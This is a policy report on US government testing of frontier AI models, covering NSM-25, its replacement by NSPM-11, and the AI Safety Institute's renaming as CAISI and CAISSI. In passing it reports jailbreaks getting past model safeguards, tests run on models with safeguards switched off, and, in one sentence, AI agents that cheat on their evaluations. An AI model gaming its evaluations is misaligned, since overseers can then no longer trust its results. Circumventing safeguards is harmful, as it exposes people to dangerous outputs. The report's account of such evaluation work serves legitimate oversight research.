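Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. Trump put the NSA in charge of evaluating potential risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. By December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) was comparing the NSA's dealings to a secret regulatory regime.

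### The case against

The main objection is that a civilian office lacks the information it most needs. Even OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which supports the idea, listed what CAISI would have to acquire: clear legal authority, enough money, data and staff from the security agencies, and access to classified computers. Khan expected the main costs to be secure computing facilities and hiring scarce experts, whom companies can pay more. Without these resources, an office can arrange for a developer to meet the NSA but cannot judge whether the NSA is right.

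An intermediary also adds a step at which information can be lost or delayed. In the hypothetical case, the company would have learned more, and sooner, if it had employed staff with security clearances and the NSA had briefed them directly. The NSA and developers were dealing directly by August 2026, when Defense One (2026) reported many conversations between the agency and industry, especially the frontier model companies. It also described months of internal debate over what role the NSA should play in American AI competitiveness.

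OpenAI had another reservation about relying on one body. It argued that companies should remain free to share models with independent researchers and other testers, because good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a "single institutional gatekeeper". This argument opposes having only one body judge the models, but still allows one office to coordinate the evaluations.

Handing everything to the security agencies would not guarantee competent testing either. The Brennan Center, writing about the 2026 order, pointed to a purge of the NSA's leadership the year before and found no explanation of how the agency would staff and fund its new work.

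These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of them concern different jobs. A civilian office is well placed to negotiate access, run open tests and explain results to developers, but not to assess a secret cyber or nuclear danger, which Biden did not ask it to do alone. His division of the work was sensible in principle. But the institute could be useful only if the NSA and the Department of Energy passed on enough detail, and the 30-day rule allowed them to withhold anything that had to stay secret.

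The larger gap was that the single contact handled testing but not security threats. On the day the memorandum was published, Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for "a clearer strategy to engage the private sector" on security risks directed at AI systems. The front door Lehane proposed would have given companies classified threat intelligence, including on economic espionage by China, as well as help with testing.

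## How much was carried out, and how long did the memorandum stay in force?

NSM-25 was in force for a little over nineteen months, from 24 October 2024 to 5 June 2026. Biden was president for less than thirteen weeks of that time, during which the AI Safety Institute formed a task force with other agencies and published test results for two new models, though much of this built on earlier arrangements. Nearly all the deadlines came due during Trump's presidency, and many of the tasks ended in a confidential report, so outsiders can judge only part of what the agencies did.

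### Testing that began before the memorandum

The institute gained access to new models through agreements it made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, eight weeks before Biden signed NSM-25. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

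NIST traced this testing to Executive Order 14110 and to leading developers' voluntary commitments to the White House. Biden's naming of the AI Safety Institute as the developers' main contact for testing confirmed a role it already had with two of the most important companies.

One of the two published tests also predates the memorandum. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. By then the American and British institutes had tested the model and given Anthropic their findings, which appeared on 19 November in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

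The American testers gave the model 40 publicly available hacking exercises. It solved 32.5% of them, while the best of the older models solved 35%. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, it did about as well as the older models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. With access to software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts. Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past the safeguards in most cases. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems.

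In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released in July. They used standard tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge, and thought at least two of the three were probably too easy for current models. According to NIST, the purpose was to learn how several institutes could run the same tests together, so the results reveal little about Llama. Because the weights were already public, the exercise also provides no evidence about testing before release.

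### The task force and the o1 test

The clearest product of the memorandum is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute announced on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* credits NSM-25 with directing the government-wide approach that the task force put into practice. The institute chaired it. The first members came from:

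- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The task force's members were to pool their expertise and equipment, develop new tests and assess risks together. Biden had asked the agencies to coordinate their testing with the institute, but had not asked for a task force by name. Neither the FBI nor ODNI was on the first list of members. The task force dealt with what models could do, and its announced work did not include warning companies about spies.

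ODNI did publish interim guidance that November on how intelligence agencies may acquire and use large AI models, according to *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The guidance covered matters such as when an agency counts as having "acquired" a model and how the rules on Americans' personal information apply. It belonged to the part of NSM-25 about the government's own use of AI.

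On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms that the American and British institutes tested a version of it before release, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the results. On the American institute's 40 hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. On the easier exercises in a separate British set, o1 scored 36% and the best comparison model scored 46%. Its biology results were about the same as the older models' results.

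These figures are rough. The testers had limited time and had to work around o1's trouble using software tools. In one test, a model tries to improve another AI model. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on it in November. On what looks like the same test in December, o1 averaged 48%, and the best of the comparison models, which included Sonnet, averaged 49%. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

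The o1 test would probably have happened without NSM-25, since OpenAI's August agreement already provided for it. The memorandum's influence is easier to see in who helped. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and experts from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology tests. NIST's summary of the Sonnet test mentions no such help. The institute announced the task force the day after it published the Sonnet results and a month before it published the o1 results, so the memorandum is a plausible cause of the change. The agencies may also have been helping informally for some time.

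### The deadlines

Only two deadlines in the public text fell before Biden left office, and neither involved developers' security or the testing of their models. One was for a working group on buying AI, and the other was for a group of the agencies' chief AI officers. The first of the deadlines that mattered to developers fell two days after Trump's inauguration.

| Task | Due | What is public |
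|---|---|---|
| Review of intelligence priorities (National Security Council staff and ODNI) | 22 January 2025 | The clause required no publication |
| Classified cyber testing (NSA) | 21 February 2025 | NSA experts helped with the o1 test in 2024 |
| Nuclear and radiological testing (Energy) | 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April | Joint work with Anthropic, some of it older than the memorandum |
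| Testing of two frontier models before release (AI Safety Institute) | 22 April 2025 | One clear case, o1 |
| Guidance for developers (AI Safety Institute) | 22 April 2025 | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 |
| Benchmarks for general skills (AI Safety Institute) | 22 April 2025 | Published tests of coding and reasoning, but as results, not as recommended benchmarks |
| List of weak points in the AI supply chain (ODNI) | 22 April 2025 | The clause required no publication |
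| Plan for classified chemical and biological tests (Energy, Homeland Security and the institute) | 22 May 2025 | The plan was for the national security adviser |
| Pilot facilities for those tests (Energy) | 21 July 2025 | The clause required no publication |
| First reports on testing and on the agencies' other tasks | 21 July 2025 | The reports were for the president |
| Guidance on AI security threats (Defense, CISA, FBI and NSA) | None | Joint guidance in May 2025 |

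It is hard to tell whether even a public task was completed, as the institute's target of testing two models shows. Sonnet does not count, because Anthropic had released it before Biden signed the memorandum, and neither does Llama, which leaves only o1. But a company and the institute can complete a test without publishing it, so the results published in late 2024 show only the minimum number of models tested and do not prove that the institute missed its target.

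The o1 test covered most of the dangers on Biden's list, including hacking, biological risks and the automation of AI development. NIST's summary has no separate section on whether o1 could carry out malicious acts on its own, although the testers gave the model tools and let it work through tasks step by step.

NIST published draft guidance for developers in July 2024, and the institute published a second draft in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. Both were drafts for public comment, but the memorandum required the institute to "issue" guidance by April 2025.

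The NSA's help with the o1 test shows that its staff were already working with the institute. It doesn't show that the classified tests Biden had ordered were carried out, because the American hacking exercises used for o1 were public.

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration started even earlier. It began examining Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the agency teamed up with Anthropic in August 2025 to build a tool for assessing nuclear knowledge. This work was close to the cooperation Biden ordered, but it does not show that the department could evaluate any new model within 30 days, as he also ordered.

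The NSA's AI Security Center, CISA and the FBI joined foreign partners in May 2025 to publish guidance on protecting the data that developers use to train and run AI systems. The guidance fits the memorandum's instruction to publish advice on known threats. But the same three agencies had issued joint guidance on secure AI deployment in April 2024, before the memorandum, and could easily have written the later document without an order from Biden.

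The remaining tasks mostly produced papers for the White House or other agencies. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, written as Trump returned to office, Shaw (2025) expected the review of intelligence priorities to be finished before the inauguration and thought it would probably inform the new administration's priorities. That is plausible, since most of the 90 days allowed for the review fell under Biden. Because the priorities are secret, the lack of public information about them doesn't show that officials ignored the order.

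Only one round of annual reports came due. The second would have been due in July 2026, about six weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum. By then the last one-off deadline, for guidance on biological research done by computer, had passed.

### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of Biden's orders and memoranda. The list, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), does not include the memorandum on AI, NSM-25. Although Executive Order 14110 had called for the memorandum, revoking the order did not automatically revoke the memorandum, because Biden had signed it on his own authority as president.

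The revocation of Executive Order 14110 made the memorandum harder to read, because section 7 took its definitions from that order. One of them was "dual-use foundation model", the term that determined when the institute had to tell a developer about a dangerous model. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the definitions still applied, because Biden had made them part of the memorandum when he signed it, but an official looking up the term would have found it in a revoked order.

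Trump also started three reviews that could have ended NSM-25. Section 3(c) of the January order required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of Biden's presidency "for harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values" and to recommend within 45 days, by 6 March, which ones to rescind. Section 3(b) told the heads of the White House councils on domestic and economic policy to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders. That review also covered NSM-25, because the memorandum's opening sentence presents it as fulfilling Executive Order 14110.

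The third review covered only AI. It came from Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January. Trump told senior White House advisers to look through actions taken under Biden's AI order for any that conflicted with his new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate.

On 14 March 2025, eight days after the adviser's deadline, Trump revoked another 18 of Biden's actions. Two were national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) does not list NSM-25.

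Trump may have left the memorandum off the list because he wanted to keep parts of it, had no replacement ready, or had more urgent things to do, so its absence does not mean that he approved of it. Whatever the reason, agencies were still legally bound by Biden's orders.

The memorandum's legal status from March 2025 to June 2026 is much clearer than its practical effect. Shaw had pointed out that Trump could informally tell the heads of the security agencies to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum, or to carry them out differently, before issuing any formal document. Such an instruction might never become public.

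A month before the rescission, at least one agency's website still cited the memorandum as the source of continuing work. NIST updated its web page on the TRAINS task force on 4 May 2026 to say that the task force had grown to include more than ten agencies, and kept the sentence crediting NSM-25. Staff may simply have added a note to an old press release without rereading it.

### Why work can continue without the order

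Presidential orders usually tell agencies how to use the powers and money Congress has already given them through legislation. If a later president withdraws an order, the agency no longer has to do the work the order required, but it may still be allowed to.

After Executive Order 14110 was repealed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) explained that the Commerce Department had created the AI Safety Institute under its own longstanding powers, so the staff could carry on unless Trump told the department to change course. ARI also expected the new administration to scrutinise the institute closely, because the order that had justified its work was gone.

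If Trump had rescinded NSM-25 on his first day, OpenAI could still have given the institute an unreleased model under its August agreement, and the NSA could still have chosen to lend a hacking expert to help test it. But the NSA would no longer have had to build its own classified tests by February or send the results to the institute within 30 days. Another agency could also have set itself up as the developers' main contact, because the institute held that position only by presidential order.

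The compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110 were easier to end than voluntary testing, which needed only a willing company and an agency with the power to do the work. The Defense Production Act allowed Biden to demand the reports but did not require them, so the companies' duty to report ended when Trump revoked the order. A later president could still use the statute to demand them again.

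This also means that an activity's survival doesn't prove the memorandum was still in force. CAISI, the institute's successor, still chaired a growing task force in 2026, but it could have done so without NSM-25.

### The forecast and the replacement

Shaw, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks in the memorandum and assessed how likely Trump was to keep its main parts. Shaw expected that the passages on bias and discrimination would probably be cut first, since Trump could remove them without affecting the rest. The measures against foreign threats would probably stay or grow, with a more explicit focus on China. The fate of the testing provisions was harder to predict. They imposed nothing on companies, which made them more likely to be kept, but an administration that saw safety work as an obstacle to innovation might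 drop them and possibly the whole memorandum.

Shaw also thought Trump might find it easier to repeal everything and write new provisions where needed. Trump eventually did this in NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June 2026. Clause 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

NSPM-11 does not define "associated guidance". The phrase most obviously refers to the framework that Biden's White House published alongside NSM-25, which set out what the security agencies could not do with AI and which uses needed extra safeguards. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers guidance that individual agencies wrote under NSM-25. Clause 3(e) requires agencies to "update" their relevant policies once the new guidance is ready, which would be odd if clause 3(f) had already abolished them all. The narrower reading, which covers only the framework, therefore seems better. It would also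 leave unaffected the institute's draft advice to developers, which began under a different order.

The forecast about foreign threats proved largely correct. NSPM-11 provides for new partnerships to protect AI companies, though its public text never mentions China. Voluntary testing by the institute's successor also continued, but without support from NSPM-11. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, and its text does not replace Biden's choice of a main contact for testing. Shaw was right that testing might be helped to survive by being voluntary. The Commerce Department's own powers mattered at least as much, because they allowed testing to outlast the 2024 memorandum.

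In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House justified the change by calling NSM-25 "outdated" and blaming it for burdening the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 itself makes a similar complaint about suppliers and adds that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed agencies down, but it attributes both problems to "previous administrations" in general.

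The first reason has some basis in the text. Biden had listed discrimination and bias among the risks that agencies had to manage, as Shaw noted when predicting that those passages would be removed. He had also required chief AI officers, governance boards and yearly inventories of high-impact uses. Whether or not these precautions were sensible, they made work for the agencies. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, opposed the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing NSPM-11 of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

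The complaint about single suppliers is weaker. NSM-25 directed officials to propose purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive. It also encouraged agencies to buy general-purpose systems together, which might favour one large supplier. But the complaint probably has more to do with events in 2026. Three months before NSPM-11, Salem reported that Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a "supply chain risk".

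Some specialists thought the White House had exaggerated the difference between the two memoranda. Michael Horowitz, who had helped write Biden's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, did not see a dramatic break either, and praised the new text's emphasis on testing and control. Both were discussing the government's own use of AI. The White House's complaints were also about that use, and neither of its stated reasons concerned warning developers about threats or testing their models before release.

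## What did the institute keep when it became CAISI?

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and remained the developers' main contact for testing. Lutnick removed safety from its name and task list, and added work on foreign models and foreign regulation. By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five large developers, up from two. In June 2026 the presidential memorandum that had made it the developers' contact ceased to apply, and Trump administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of models.

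### The announcement beside clause 3.3(c)

Some of the wording in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is very close to NSM-25's clause on testing, though the statement does not mention the memorandum.

| Subject | Clause 3.3(c), October 2024 | Announcement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The government's primary point of contact for private AI developers | "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" |
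| Purpose of the contact | Voluntary testing before and after release, for safety, security and trustworthiness | Testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI |
| Unclassified tests | Commerce leads them | CAISI leads them |
| Dangers named | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
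| Civil rights | Privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, where appropriate | None |
| Foreign models | None | Their capabilities, their spread, and any backdoors or covert behaviour |
| Standards | None | Help for industry with voluntary standards, and US "dominance" of international ones |
| Foreign regulation | None | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology |

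The first three rows matter most to a company with a new model to test, and they changed little. The institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already covered joint research, so that was not new in practice either. The institute's contact with developers was still for testing. None of the six tasks Lutnick listed involves warning a developer that someone is trying to steal its model, though "securing" AI might suggest help against spies. He also left out the institute's second contact role under NSM-25, which was to tell a developer when an agency found its model dangerous.

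The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the old name. The word "demonstrable" suggests that Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on dangers that testers can already show, and he dropped system autonomy from the listed risks. That now looks like a poor choice, since by November 2026 the Associated Press was reporting growing public anxiety about AI agents that their makers can't control. CAISI could still study autonomy because the list was introduced with "such as", and it has since written about AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

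Lutnick justified the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This seems to have had little to do with the institute's testing, which was voluntary. The complaint fits the civil-rights passage of clause 3.3(c) better, though even there testers only had to consider certain risks where appropriate.

For another year, NSM-25 required the renamed institute to follow the parts of Biden's list that Lutnick had left out, because a departmental announcement cannot amend a presidential memorandum.

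Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan and industry support. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The table supports both accounts, because MacKenzie was describing the testing and Carvao the purposes it was meant to serve.

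### What the AI Action Plan added

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended policies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, shows how often the drafters turned to CAISI. It was to:

- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate";
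- help write guidelines for federal agencies that want to evaluate AI systems themselves;
- bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare testing methods;
- join a programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack;
- help run a hackathon in which academics would look for security flaws and other weaknesses in AI systems.

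The plan also recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. This was the closest the White House came to endorsing the institute's previous role, and NSM-25 was still in force at the time.

Another recommendation put CAISI in a group with the intelligence community, the Energy Department and two White House offices that would "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, a role a civilian testing office would not normally have. The intelligence would help CAISI judge how far ahead American models were. But the recommendation does not mention American developers as recipients, and intelligence on foreign projects would not cover, for example, a foreign service recruiting one of Anthropic's engineers.

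### Agreements with developers

CAISI kept the two August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but, according to MeriTalk, renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. This probably brought them closer to Lutnick's list. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in a technology policy database, the new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions let testers find out whether a model can answer questions that its public version refuses, such as one about nerve agents.

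Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements are also the best evidence for continuity, because more developers had now agreed to the kind of testing Biden wanted than had done so under Biden. His memorandum was still in effect, with a month remaining.

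NIST also lists a CAISI research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, on evaluating AI systems at the purchasing stage. The memorandum expanded CAISI's work, since the institute had no special role in purchasing under NSM-25. CAISI also joined a NIST initiative on technical standards for AI agents, which NIST wants industry to lead.

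In February 2025, before the renaming, the institute signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership produced its first result in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject. A legitimate chemist might ask these questions, but the answers could also help someone make a weapon.

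Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best was right roughly 67% of the time. They also answered most of the questions that they themselves had marked as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals where risk was high and benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

### What CAISI tested

Under its new name, CAISI became best known for its reports on Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Senator Budd's office credited this work with revealing significant security vulnerabilities so that American businesses could avoid unsafe software.

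The third report, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI, which finished testing the model on 8 July, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found that its general abilities matched those of an OpenAI model from December 2025 and that its hacking abilities matched those of an Anthropic model from February 2026. On these figures, the best Chinese open model was about six months behind the American frontier overall and about four months behind in hacking.

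CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), includes a test based on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could, and it earned points for each stage it reached. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

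GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models. None of the publicly available attacks that try to take over an AI agent worked on it.

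CAISI also disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Because the test is private, developers cannot train a model on the answers.

According to the appendix, CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, the filters around a model, switched off. The refusals the models had learned in training stayed on. Customers could not get those versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably arranged access. That would mean the agreements were still working in the summer of 2026, after Trump had rescinded NSM-25.

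There is less to report on CAISI's work with the NSA and the Energy Department, though it still chaired the TRAINS task force, which includes both. Lutnick told CAISI in his announcement to develop methods and run evaluations with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence community. NIST also signed a memorandum with the Energy Department on the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science, but NIST names only biotechnology, quantum science and materials as its fields. None of this shows how often the security agencies tested a developer's model with CAISI, or what they let CAISI see.

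### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar reported on 9 June 2026 that the White House was restricting CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to apply while agencies carried out the June 2026 executive order, which created a separate, classified testing process. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

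CAISI was still expected to test models internally and to work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and did not deny the report.

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Criminals can learn which model to use from a report that one is unusually good at attacking browsers, and a detailed account of how testers got past its safeguards could save them some work. But these risks are a better reason to delay or edit a report than to stop all reports. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued for publication in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios. He said open findings help other researchers and the developers themselves, and asked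 the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

Three weeks later CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment, which included scores for American models. Either the pause had an exception for Chinese models or someone had relaxed it. Any relaxation was limited. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had started asking why. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions.

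As of December, the centre can still publish its methods, so "stopped publishing its research" is slightly too broad. On 24 November it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help that a model gives its user. Comments are open until 22 February. Scale could also publish DualChem. But reports like the one the institute issued on o1 in 2024, which told the public what the government had found in a new American model, have largely disappeared.

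The pause may not have affected developers. CAISI can give a company its test results without publishing them, and nothing in the reporting suggests that officials told it to stop sharing them. But outsiders can no longer check whether the testing is any good or whether a company acted on the results.

### Money, directors and the White House

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is small for an office meant to test models from five of the world's richest developers and follow China's progress. AP also noted that the centre had lost staff.

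CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns and removed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Washington Post sources who said officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was then in dispute. Expertise in frontier models is hard to find outside the companies that build them. If a past job at one of those companies can disqualify a director, few candidates will qualify, and who qualifies could change with the administration's disputes.

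His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall left after three months, which left federal AI oversight without a permanent head, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman still held both jobs in November.

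In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This second renaming changed almost nothing else. The centre's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's June 2025 description with "SI" in place of "AI", and the centre is still "industry's primary point of contact".

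Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This change is less visible than the others but may matter more. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, which it needs.

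The White House already received the institute's findings under NSM-25, but receiving findings is different from supervising the people who write them. Under an informal arrangement, there is no published rule about who may change a report, and a developer that lends the centre an unreleased model would have good reason to ask who can.

### What the role rests on now

When Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, he removed the only presidential order that made CAISI the government's main contact for AI developers. NSPM-11, which replaced it, is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, does not mention CAISI and names no main contact for developers. The executive order of 2 June had already put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of its new tests.

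The contact role is therefore based on Lutnick's announcement and a web page, neither of which binds the Energy Department or the NSA. Lutnick could also withdraw the announcement as easily as he issued it. The 30-day rule for sending test results to the centre lapsed when NSM-25 did.

The agreements with the five developers do not depend on either memorandum, but they last only as long as both sides want them. A 2020 law directs NIST to work on AI standards and ways of managing AI risks. This gives the centre's research a legal basis, but the law does not mention the centre or make it a point of contact. The Action Plan is White House policy and consists of recommendations.

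Congress could establish the centre in law. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. A House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar centre at NIST without "safety" in its name. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 still listed clear legal authority among the things CAISI lacked.

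Not everyone who wants a check on the NSA looks to the centre to provide it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objected in October that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a dangerous model and decide which models meet it. It proposed that government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. NIST would have the smaller task of publishing the criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to new models.

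## How do agencies pass threat information to developers now?

Agencies can warn AI developers publicly, in an advisory, or privately, in a briefing or a restricted report. The best-documented warning so far was a public one in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies that had been copying American models. Private warnings leave fewer public records. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Defense and Energy Departments, ODNI and the NSA to form security partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026, but he let the agencies decide whether those partnerships would include threat intelligence.

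### The proposed sharing centre

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, dated 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office, describes what the agency does with information that companies send it about AI threats. CISA checks the information, combines it with other reports, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then pass the result to other companies and to federal, state and local governments, with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how widely recipients may share a warning. "Red" limits it to the people who received it, and "clear" lets them publish it.

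Anonymity matters to a developer that doesn't want its competitors to learn it was hacked. But the procedure begins when a company notices something wrong. A developer that has unknowingly hired a spy has nothing to report, so an agency has to contact it first.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Companies in industries such as banking and electricity already use ISACs to exchange warnings with each other and with the government. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director responsible for creating the AI center. Cybersecurity Dive noted when the plan came out that it would be the first ISAC without a specific sector.

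The centre's stated purpose was to share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Its main audience would therefore be organisations that use AI, such as power companies and hospitals, though developers would presumably join too. That purpose would clearly cover a flaw in a model that helps run a water plant, but less clearly a plot to steal the model's weights from its developer.

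The plan also called for Homeland Security to issue guidance on fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems, and for agencies to use existing channels to tell companies about AI vulnerabilities they already knew of. Another recommendation, closer to what Biden's fact sheet had promised, was for CAISI, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers on security. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's role as helping to protect the private sector from risks "including malicious cyber actors". But an agency can help protect a company by testing its products for weaknesses, without telling it who is attacking.

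More than six months after the plan, the sharing centre still did not exist. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called its development an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters he didn't know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right".

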